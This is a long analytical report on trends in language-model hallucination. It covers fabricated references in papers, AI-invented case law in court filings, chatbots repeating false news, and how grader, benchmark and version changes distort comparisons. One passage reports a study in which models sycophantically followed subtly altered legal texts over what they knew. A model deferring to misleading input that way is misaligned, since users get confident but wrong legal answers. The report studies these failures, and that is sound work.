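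The figures don't support Yesil Science's description of this as a shift to "real papers cited for claims they never actually made". A citation with a wrong PubMed number may still point to a paper that supports the claim. Such errors are a nuisance, but software can catch them. Shin and colleagues also tested an automatic checker on 270 references that experts had already judged, and it found 60 of the 62 bad ones.

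Some products still fabricate references more often than others. In *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* (2026), 71 of ChatGPT's 90 references were real articles and 46 were exactly right, while 82 of Grok's were real and 71 were exactly right.

### Legal sources

Legal researchers studied unsupported citations early because lawyers rely on what a case decided as well as on its existence. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on randomly chosen US federal court cases, with questions ranging from which court decided a case to what its central holding was. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The researchers supplied the cases for most questions, so these rates mainly measure false statements about real cases and aren't comparable with the 18% of GPT-4's academic references that were fabricated.

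*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) then tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which look up real legal documents before they answer. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, even if every case it cited was real.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why real documents are not enough. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, along with legal texts that had been subtly altered, for example by changing the date on which a law took effect. Although the prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading text, they tended to follow it over what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more. The test didn't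 ask for citations, but a model could be misled in the same way when a tool retrieves an outdated or irrelevant law.

HalluHard is the closest thing to a retest on recent models. GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-5 on its legal questions, but web search did not improve GPT-5.2's results.

### Whether unsupported citations have replaced fabricated ones

Fabrications now make up a much smaller share of citation errors than they did in 2023, at least for the strongest models. As fabrications become rarer, unsupported citations can make up a larger share of the errors without becoming more common.

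A better model may also produce more unsupported citations, because it cites more real sources and only a real source can be checked for support. Suppose that half of an older model's 100 citations are fabricated and 30% of the real ones don't support the text, which leaves 15 unsupported citations. If a newer model fabricates only 5 of its 100 citations and 20% of the real ones don't support the text, it produces 19. The newer model has lower rates of both errors but gives readers more citations that look sound until they open the source.

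In HalluHard, web search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references on questions about research papers, but it hardly changed the share of claims whose cited reference was valid but didn't support them.

A direct comparison between versions found milder problems. Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, put the same 61 patients' questions to ChatGPT-4o in December 2024 and to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, then asked each model for references. Two urologists read the sources. The share that fully supported the claims rose from 80% to 86%, and in 2026 only six sources (2.6%) gave no support. The share from high-quality publishers rose from 77% to 97%.

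The six-point gain is borderline statistically significant, and the urologists knew which version they were grading. Even so, the gain is hard to reconcile with a large rise in unsupported citations. The result probably differs from HalluHard's because the questions call for general patient advice, which any of many reputable sources can support.

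## Fabrications found in papers, court filings and news answers

In tests with fixed prompts, the strongest models now invent far fewer references than GPT-3.5 did in 2023. Yet researchers have found a growing number of invented references in published papers, and judges found more and more of them in court filings until early 2026. This can happen because the number of fabrications that reach readers depends not only on how often a model errs, but also on how much people use the models, which ones they use and how carefully they check the output.

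### References to papers that don't exist

The largest audit is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Cornell and Berkeley. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

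The researchers searched for each title in two large databases of academic work and found a match for 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and to repair titles that their software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

A real reference can still go unmatched because authors make mistakes, software misreads reference lists, and some works are missing from every database. These problems also existed before ChatGPT, so the researchers used the earlier years as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they count only the excess as fabricated. For example, if 1% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimate would be 0.4%, although the actual calculation uses a regression. This method estimates the total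 but doesn't show which references are fake.

| Collection | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, maths and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 by extending the trend to December. A projection from August can't be precise to six digits, but the order of magnitude is probably right. PubMed Central contributes nearly two thirds of the August total, apparently after the researchers scaled their sample up to the whole archive.

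The researchers consider the estimate a lower bound, mainly because they checked only titles and tolerated small differences in spelling and format. A real title with invented authors therefore passes. An invented title also passes if several papers have already cited it, because the researchers accepted consistent citations on Google Scholar as evidence that a work exists. The four collections also cover only part of the scientific literature.

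The estimate could still be too high if something other than language models made titles harder to match after 2022. For instance, databases have had less time to list the works that a 2025 paper cites. However, unmatched references were more common in arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more of these signs, so language models probably explain most of the rise.

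The fabrications are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half their references rose by only 0.1 points. This looks more like many authors accepting a few suggestions without checking them than a surge in machine-made papers. Affected papers also tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on similar papers without the problem.

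Moderators and journal editors caught few nonexistent references. About 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and 85% of those in bioRxiv preprints remained when the preprints later appeared in journals.

### Why a second audit found so few

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published a much smaller count in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part. The fabricated references appeared in 2,810 PubMed Central articles published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many fabricated references for August 2025 alone.

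Timing explains part of this difference, since the Topaz audit includes 2023, when fabrications were rarer. But Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also reports that one paper in 458 had a fabricated reference in 2025. If affected papers averaged 1.4 such references each, as they did over the whole period, about one in 12,500 of the references checked was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 is one in 370, more than thirty times as high.

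The Topaz team's estimate is probably lower mainly because of which references they checked. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they kept only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. An invented paper has no PubMed record, so a reference to it can have an identifier only if a person or program attached a different paper's number. The team therefore probably excluded most of the invented references. If 1.2% of the excluded references were fabricated, they would account for the entire higher estimate.

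The two teams also had different aims. Topaz and colleagues judged references one by one and used AI to separate true fabrications from trivial discrepancies such as shortened titles. Practical Neurology notes that they estimated how many of their flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones they missed. Their figure of 4,046 counts suspected fabrications they identified individually, whereas the larger figure is an estimate of a total.

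The audits agree that fabricated references are becoming more common. One paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise in about three years. Many news reports cite a twelvefold rise, which counts fabricated references rather than affected papers. The Topaz team could not determine the cause, but they mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell ready-made papers.

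### From one airline case to more than 2,000 decisions

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. Their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

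Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. An accusation from the other side isn't enough, although he makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database also covers false quotations and real cases that a filing misdescribes. *Mata* had seven misdescriptions of case law in addition to the invented decisions.

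| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure is from Willison, who had hoped in 2023 that publicity around *Mata* would warn other lawyers off. The second is from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the third is from the database. The latest is from Robert's interview with Charlotin for the *ABA Journal*, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

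Langham (2026) counts 37 American entries from 2024 and 524 from 2025. Part of that increase arose because Charlotin started looking for cases only in 2025, and older decisions are harder to find. That can't explain the further 668 American decisions from the first seven months of 2026.

Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). These litigants often lack access to the paid databases that lawyers use to look up cases, so they are less able to catch an invented one.

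Charlotin doesn't find the total alarming, telling Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." American federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. But the database includes a fabrication only if somebody noticed it and a judge wrote about it, and nobody knows how many filings escaped notice.

### The decline during 2026

Charlotin logged 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, this would be the first count from actual use to move in the same direction as the test results.

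The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin seems to find many decisions late. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, 944 entries date from before 2026, but the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so late discoveries have raised the earlier total by a third. A similar increase would lift the third quarter of 2026 to about 500 decisions, more than in the first quarter. It would not erase the drop in the fourth quarter, but that quarter's figure is the most recent and so the least complete.

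Falling use of AI is an unlikely explanation. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

A change in the type of error could also lower the count. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating". *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the same court as observing that it now often takes the form of false quotes or misstated law. Those errors are harder to find than an invented case. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) tested a GPT-5 system that could search legal databases and the web on a set of altered legal briefs. The system caught every nonexistent citation and 84% of the misrepresented cases, but only 18% of the wrong page references, mostly because free databases often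 omit the official page numbers. If software like this spreads, invented cases should disappear from filings well before the subtler errors do.

Liu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that better models explain the whole decline. They gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 regressed by a statistically significant amount, hallucinating 6.6% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less familiar ones that take longer to check. The people who appear most often in Charlotin's database may well be using free models, while many published tests cover the strongest paid ones.

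### News answers after chatbots gained web search

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. It gives each chatbot three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares two audits of ten chatbots. The last row of the table below is the remainder.

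| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Didn't answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The headline that false information doubled is accurate, but users also got more correct answers. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that a broader failure rate, which also counts refusals to answer, fell from 49% to 35%. On these figures, the 2025 chatbots are the worse choice if the harm of repeating a false claim is more than about 0.8 times the benefit of debunking one.

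NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Earlier chatbots often declined to discuss recent events because their training data ended before them. With search, the chatbots answered every prompt, but they took some answers from unreliable sites, including a few that Russian disinformation networks had set up for chatbots to draw on. Between the two audits, correct responses rose by 14 percentage points and false ones by 17, so more than half of the added answers were false, compared with 26% of the answers chatbots attempted in 2024. The comparison is loose because NewsGuard uses new claims in each audit. The higher rate would make sense if the questions chatbots used to decline were the hard ones, about events too recent for anyone to have checked.

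Search also changed the kind of mistake chatbots make. An invented court case appears in no source, but a chatbot that repeats a false news story may be summarizing a web page accurately. In June 2025, NewsGuard tested chatbots on a claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The freight airline Cargolux said that none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site had already reported the story, and copies of it filled the search results. Better factual recall would not have helped, because the event was new. A model needed to weigh the airline's flight data against a widely repeated report.

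Better sources seem to help more than better models do. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which leading models checked facts poorly even with reasoning and web search, but improved when researchers gave them carefully selected evidence.

NewsGuard's averages are rough. Each chatbot gets three prompts for each of ten claims, so a single answer moves its score by more than three points. The results also vary from month to month. In June 2025, the chatbots repeated false claims 28% of the time and gave no answer 12% of the time. The rate of repeated false claims rose by seven points over the next two months. The score also combines two different failures, writing propaganda on request and misinforming a person who asks an honest question.

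The rates also varied widely between products. Euronews (2025) reports that Claude repeated false claims in 10% of answers in August 2025, Gemini in 17% and ChatGPT in 40%. Mistral's rate was 37% in both years, while Perplexity's rose from zero to 46%. All these chatbots could search the web by then, so search alone doesn't determine how often a chatbot repeats false claims.

### News audits in 2026

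NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a false-claim rate of just over 28% for January, with DeepSeek added to the original ten chatbots. That is about the same as in June 2025, so the rate didn't keep rising.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots, conducted with NewsGuard that July. The test used two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. This result isn't comparable with those of NewsGuard's regular audits, because the test left out requests to write misinformation and covered only state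 propaganda.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which the yearly audits don't do. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. So a rise in false answers after chatbots gained web access doesn't mean their users would have been better off searching for themselves.

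More answers contain some error than get the main point wrong. NPR checked only the central claim of each story, while a Forum AI study looked for any factual error and found at least one in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

### How fabrications can rise while the rate falls

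For references, a simple product connects the tests with the counts from actual use:

$$\text{published fabrications} = \text{references supplied by AI} \times \text{fabrication rate} \times \text{share nobody catches}.$$

Tests measure the second factor, while audits of papers measure the product. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the difference.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| References supplied by AI | 1 million | 30 million |
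| Fabrication rate | 20% | 2% |
| Fabricated references | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Published, if authors catch half in the later period only | 200,000 | 300,000 |

The fabrication rate falls tenfold, but use rises thirtyfold, so models produce three times as many fabrications. Even if authors start catching half of them, readers still see more than before.

Nobody has measured how many references in papers come from AI, so counting the fabricated ones isn't enough to determine how often models invent references. An audit estimated that 0.39% of references in arXiv papers from August 2025 were fabricated. If authors checked none of the references their models supplied, this could equally mean that AI supplied about 2% of all references and invented 20% of those, or that it supplied about 20% and invented 2%. Zhao and colleagues point out that fabrications kept rising despite progress in reasoning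 models and web search, but that progress may still have lowered the rate at which models invent references. They suggest that search tools may have contributed to the rise by making it easier to use AI to find references.

This evidence also lags behind model releases. The audit ends in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and authors wrote most of those papers months earlier with older models, so it contains almost no information about the models of late 2025 and 2026. The Topaz audit runs six months longer, but publication delays affect it too. Court decisions also come some time after the filings they discuss.

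Even a timely count would rarely show which model was used. Many entries in Charlotin's database list the AI tool as "unidentified" or "implied". Others name only ChatGPT, which has run on a long series of models since 2022 and gives free and paying users different ones. The 2026 total would count a lawyer who used an old free model that year the same as one who used the latest model.

Better detection can raise or lower the counts. As judges and opposing lawyers learn to look for invented cases, they find more of them, so Charlotin's total could grow even if fabrications in filings didn't increase. But lawyers who run the same checks before filing keep the total lower. The researchers who audited papers applied one method to every year, so greater vigilance among readers can't explain the rise they found. Automatic reference checks by journals would still lower the count, even if the models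 didn't change.

The chatbot audits come closer to measuring a generation of models, because NewsGuard knows which product gave each answer. But NewsGuard tests the model together with a search engine and whatever is on the web that month. If Gemini repeats fewer false claims than it did a year earlier, Google may have improved the model or the search results, or fact-checkers may have checked that month's stories sooner.

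## How the choice of measure changes the trend

Test results can differ from counts from real use because they measure different things, but results from two versions of the same test can differ just as much. On a well-known leaderboard, GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.4% of its summaries in August 2025 and in more than 10% later that year, after the company behind the leaderboard had replaced the documents being summarized. Changes in questions, graders and settings can reverse a trend.

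### Summaries of short documents

Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, asks each model to summarize a document using only what the document states. A grading model called HHEM compares the summary with the document and scores it from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes documents that a model declined to summarize.

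The first set had 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, and the rates cover the 831 that every model summarized. The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* has these figures:

| Developer | Hallucination rate, from older models to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.9%, GPT-4 1.8%, GPT-4o 1.5%, o1 2.4%, GPT-4.5 1.2%, o3 6.8%, GPT-5 (high reasoning) 1.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 17.4%, Claude 3 Opus 10.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6%, Claude Opus 4 4.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 4.2% |
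| Google | PaLM 2 14.1%, Gemini Pro 7.7%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 9.1%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 0.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) 2.6% |

Anthropic's hallucination rates fell steeply and then leveled off. Google's fell even further, then rose slightly. OpenAI's show no clear trend, though o3 did poorly. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo could summarize a short news story faithfully, so its successors had little left to improve.

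The closed-book results don't support Vectara's view that a model's hallucination rate in summaries is a good analogue for how truthful it is overall. GPT-4o mini hallucinated in 1.7% of its summaries but answered 90% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. GLM-4-9B-Chat, with only 9 billion parameters, hallucinated in 1.3% of its summaries, a lower rate than any Claude model's.

The test had also become too easy to separate the leading models. GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-4 is only two or three summaries out of 831. The 95% interval around GPT-4o's 1.5% runs from about 0.9% to 2.6%, which includes every OpenAI figure in the table except o3's.

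### A new grader for the same summaries

Vectara has also changed its grader. The table below compares the August 2025 figures with those in the November 2023 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which used the first version of HHEM.

| Model | First grader, 2023 | HHEM-2.1, 2025 | Average summary, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 81.1 words |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% | 84.1 words |
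| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% | 84.9 words |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% | 119.9 words |

Vectara almost certainly graded the same saved summaries twice, because their average lengths match to a tenth of a word. With the new grader, GPT-4's hallucination rate fell by 40% and the smallest Llama model's doubled. The rate fell 1.8 points from GPT-4's 3.0% in 2023 to GPT-4.5's 1.2% in 2025, but two thirds of that drop came from the change of grader.

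The newer figures are probably closer to the truth. Vectara reported that HHEM-2.1 scored more than 30% higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of hallucination detection, with a score that penalizes both missed hallucinations and false alarms. However, HHEM is Vectara's own product, and the company's language model is near the top of the 2025 list, with a hallucination rate of 0.9%.

### A harder set of documents

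In late 2025, Vectara replaced the documents because the best models' scores had become too close together. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as a page from a technical manual on how a processor chooses its startup mode. Vectara also changed the prompt to forbid inference and limit the summary to a fifth of the original's length.

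| Model | Old documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (May 2025 version) | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 13.6% |

Flash-Lite had the lowest rate on the new documents, but gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 with high reasoning both had lower rates than Flash-Lite on the old ones.

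The change of test is large enough to explain the whole fivefold rise that a chart joining the two sets would show for Google's Pro models, from 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate for gpt-oss-120b also more than quadrupled, even though it is an open-weight model whose parameters are fixed. Gemini 3 Pro may still be worse than its predecessor at this task, but only results for both models on the same documents could show it.

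Longer summaries alone could raise the rate, since each extra claim is another chance for error. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles and for more complex ones.

It is less clear why so many reasoning models did badly. They may draw more conclusions of their own, which the new prompt forbids, but Vectara didn't test this. On the old documents, reasoning had no consistent effect. GPT-5 did much better with high reasoning than with minimal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about the same with and without reasoning (4.5% and 4.4%), and DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was more than three times that of DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on.

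### Right once or right every time

In most tests, models answer each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, measures how often models get easy questions right every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. The models had no search or other tools and no system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a developer adds before the user's message.

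The researchers asked each question six times and estimated the chance that four tries at all four variants, 16 in total, would all be right. If a model gets *c* of the six tries right, the chance that four tries drawn from them are all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}},$$

and a family's score is the product of this figure over its four questions. With six right the figure is 1, and with five it is 5/15, so a single mistake in 24 tries cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%.

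The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average on the strict score was 86%. The two measures also give different impressions of progress:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 tries right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single try right | 96.8% | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
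| All 16 tries right | 83.4% | 92.4% | 49.7% | 73.7% |

Neither company improved by the first measure. By the second, OpenAI gained 1 point and Anthropic 8. By the third, OpenAI gained 9 points and Anthropic 24.

The strict score depends on how a model's mistakes are spread across questions, as well as on how many it makes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were scattered at random, a single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a strict score of about 70%. It scored 92.4% because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. The score is therefore higher for a model that repeats its mistakes than for one with the same number of scattered mistakes, even though repeated mistakes are harder for a user to detect by asking again.

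We can learn little about factual recall from these results, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. They are still relevant to false statements made as fact, because only 4% of the wrong answers were refusals to give a definite answer.

### Reasoning effort, search and prompts

Many models now let users set the amount of reasoning, and that setting can determine which generation scores higher. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 9 points above GPT-6 Astra's. Kelly and colleagues found that at the low setting, GPT-6 Astra's score fell by only 2.5 points while GPT-6.2 Astra's fell by 18 to 20, which put the newer model about 7 points behind. Neither gap is very precise, since the intervals at the highest setting are about 4 to 6 points either side. Still, a company that tested only one setting could truthfully report progress or decline depending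 on which setting it used.

Search can have a larger effect. It raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA by 40 points, more than twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without search. The prompt mostly affects how often models decline to answer, as Epoch AI's change of prompt showed.

### Questions that an earlier model failed

Test makers often keep only questions that existing models get wrong, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This lowers the scores of the models used for screening even if their mistakes are random. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, and the test makers ask each question four times and keep those it misses at least once. They keep 34% of the questions. The model answered those questions correctly in only 71% of its screening attempts, but it would score 90% if asked them again. A newer model of the same ability would also score 90%, which would look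 like a 19-point improvement over the screening results.

Kelly and colleagues screened their questions on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, keeping a question only if at least one model failed it at least once. This biases the results against the screening models, so their scores would be a poor starting point for a trend. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, which avoids the worst of this bias.

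### Graders and confidence scores

Faulty questions can make a model appear to hallucinate. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of the 251 question families that were easy enough for people, after an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Without these removals, flaws in the test might have caused much of the remaining error among the best models.

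They also had a second model review the answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and it judged about 3% of them possibly correct. This review could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

Measures of how a model expresses doubt are even more sensitive to the grader. On the questions each company's models failed, one grading model found hedging in 39% of answers from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second grading model found 26%, 10% and 6%. The order is the same, but changing graders could make a company appear to cut its hedging by a third. Nobody labeled the correct answers for hedging, so the figures don't show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

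For calibration, the way researchers ask for confidence can matter as much as the model, as o3's results on easy maths problems showed. The formula matters too. Suppose an older model's confidence is 10 points too high on every answer. Its successor is only 2 points too high on nine tenths of its answers but 50 points too high on the rest:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.07 |
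| RMS calibration error | 0.10 | √(0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.50²) = 0.16 |

RMS calibration error and expected calibration error (ECE) showed opposite trends, with calibration improving on one and getting worse on the other. RMS error is the better guide for readers worried about a few badly overconfident answers, and ECE is better for those interested in the typical answer.

### Old models in new papers

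Publication delay adds a further distortion, since a paper can appear long after the release of the models it tests. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models. The median time from the release of the newest model tested to publication was 474 days, or nearly 16 months.

| Year of publication | Median age of newest model | Published after a successor's release |
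|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 92% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 days | 97% |

(The last column covers only publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor.)

A typical paper from July 2026 tested no model released after January 2025, so it excluded o3 and GPT-5. A review that sorted results by publication year would attribute a 2024 model's errors to 2026 and could miss an improvement. Sorting by the model's release date avoids this.

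Most of the delay in journal articles comes before the journal receives the manuscript. In articles with usable dates, the newest model was a median of 299 days old at that point, and publication took a further 137 days. In preprints, the newest model was a median of 218 days old, so preprints are a better source for recent models, though they also lag behind model releases.

The sample isn't representative of all research on language models, since many of the papers are medical. The 2024 papers came almost entirely from existing reviews and the 2026 papers almost entirely from new searches, so small differences between years mean little. The general finding is still well supported. Gabashvili cites a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers with a median age of 14.2 months.

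### Models that nobody can retest

One remedy would be to run today's tests on older models, but companies keep withdrawing those models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, searched 74,029 papers on language processing and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these had used at least one version that the company had since deprecated, or marked for withdrawal. About a third had used a version that was already shut down, and in 1,348 papers every closed model used from these companies had been shut down.

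Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Omitting the version matters even for models that are still available, because a name such as "GPT-4o" covers several versions that can score differently, as they did on SimpleQA.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,931 mentions of models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of them, the company had retired the model before publication or was due to do so within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic withdrew it in October 2025. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Opus in January 2026. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and o1 for retirement in October 2026 and the original GPT-5 for 11 December.

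Most of the series on hallucination start with these models, so a new test can't extend those series backwards. The problem can arise within a single project. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to screen questions in the summer of 2026, but by the time they ran the final evaluation, Google was sending requests for it to a newer model. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone with a copy can run them again.

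### What a sound comparison needs

A sound comparison uses the same questions for every model. Reused questions can leak into training data, so some should stay private. In Humanity's First Exam, 432 of the 544 questions are private. If the questions must change, researchers should run several models on both sets. Even then, they can't convert old scores into new ones with a single factor, because the change affects models differently. When Vectara changed its documents, Flash-Lite's hallucination rate rose by 0.4 points and gpt-oss-120b's by more than 7.

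Researchers should also test one panel of older and newer models with the same prompt, grader and access to search. Queen and Zou's retest of published findings on 20 models comes close to this. Reasoning effort is harder to hold constant, because "high" means different things in different models. At their highest settings on Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens and Gemini 4 Neon used 9,852, and companies don't count these tokens in the same way. Results at both the lowest and highest settings would at least show whether the trend depends on the setting.

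The results should give the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, with an interval for each. Readers can then see whether wrong answers rose along with accuracy, and can work out any of the usual hallucination rates themselves. For calibration, the bins and the method of asking for confidence should stay fixed too, and a Brier score would provide a check that doesn't depend on bins.

Question-by-question results make the intervals much narrower. Suppose an older model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and its successor 270. If these were results from two separate sets of questions, the 3-point improvement would have a margin of about 4 points either way and could easily be chance. On the same questions, let *b* be the number that only the older model got wrong and *c* the number that only the newer one did. The standard error of the improvement is

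$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

With *b* = 50 and *c* = 20, the margin shrinks to about 1.6 points, and the improvement is very unlikely to be chance.

Finally, researchers should record the exact model version and the date, and keep the replies. They can't use saved replies to test the model on new questions, but they can score them with a better grader after the model is no longer available, as Vectara apparently did with GPT-4's summaries from 2023.
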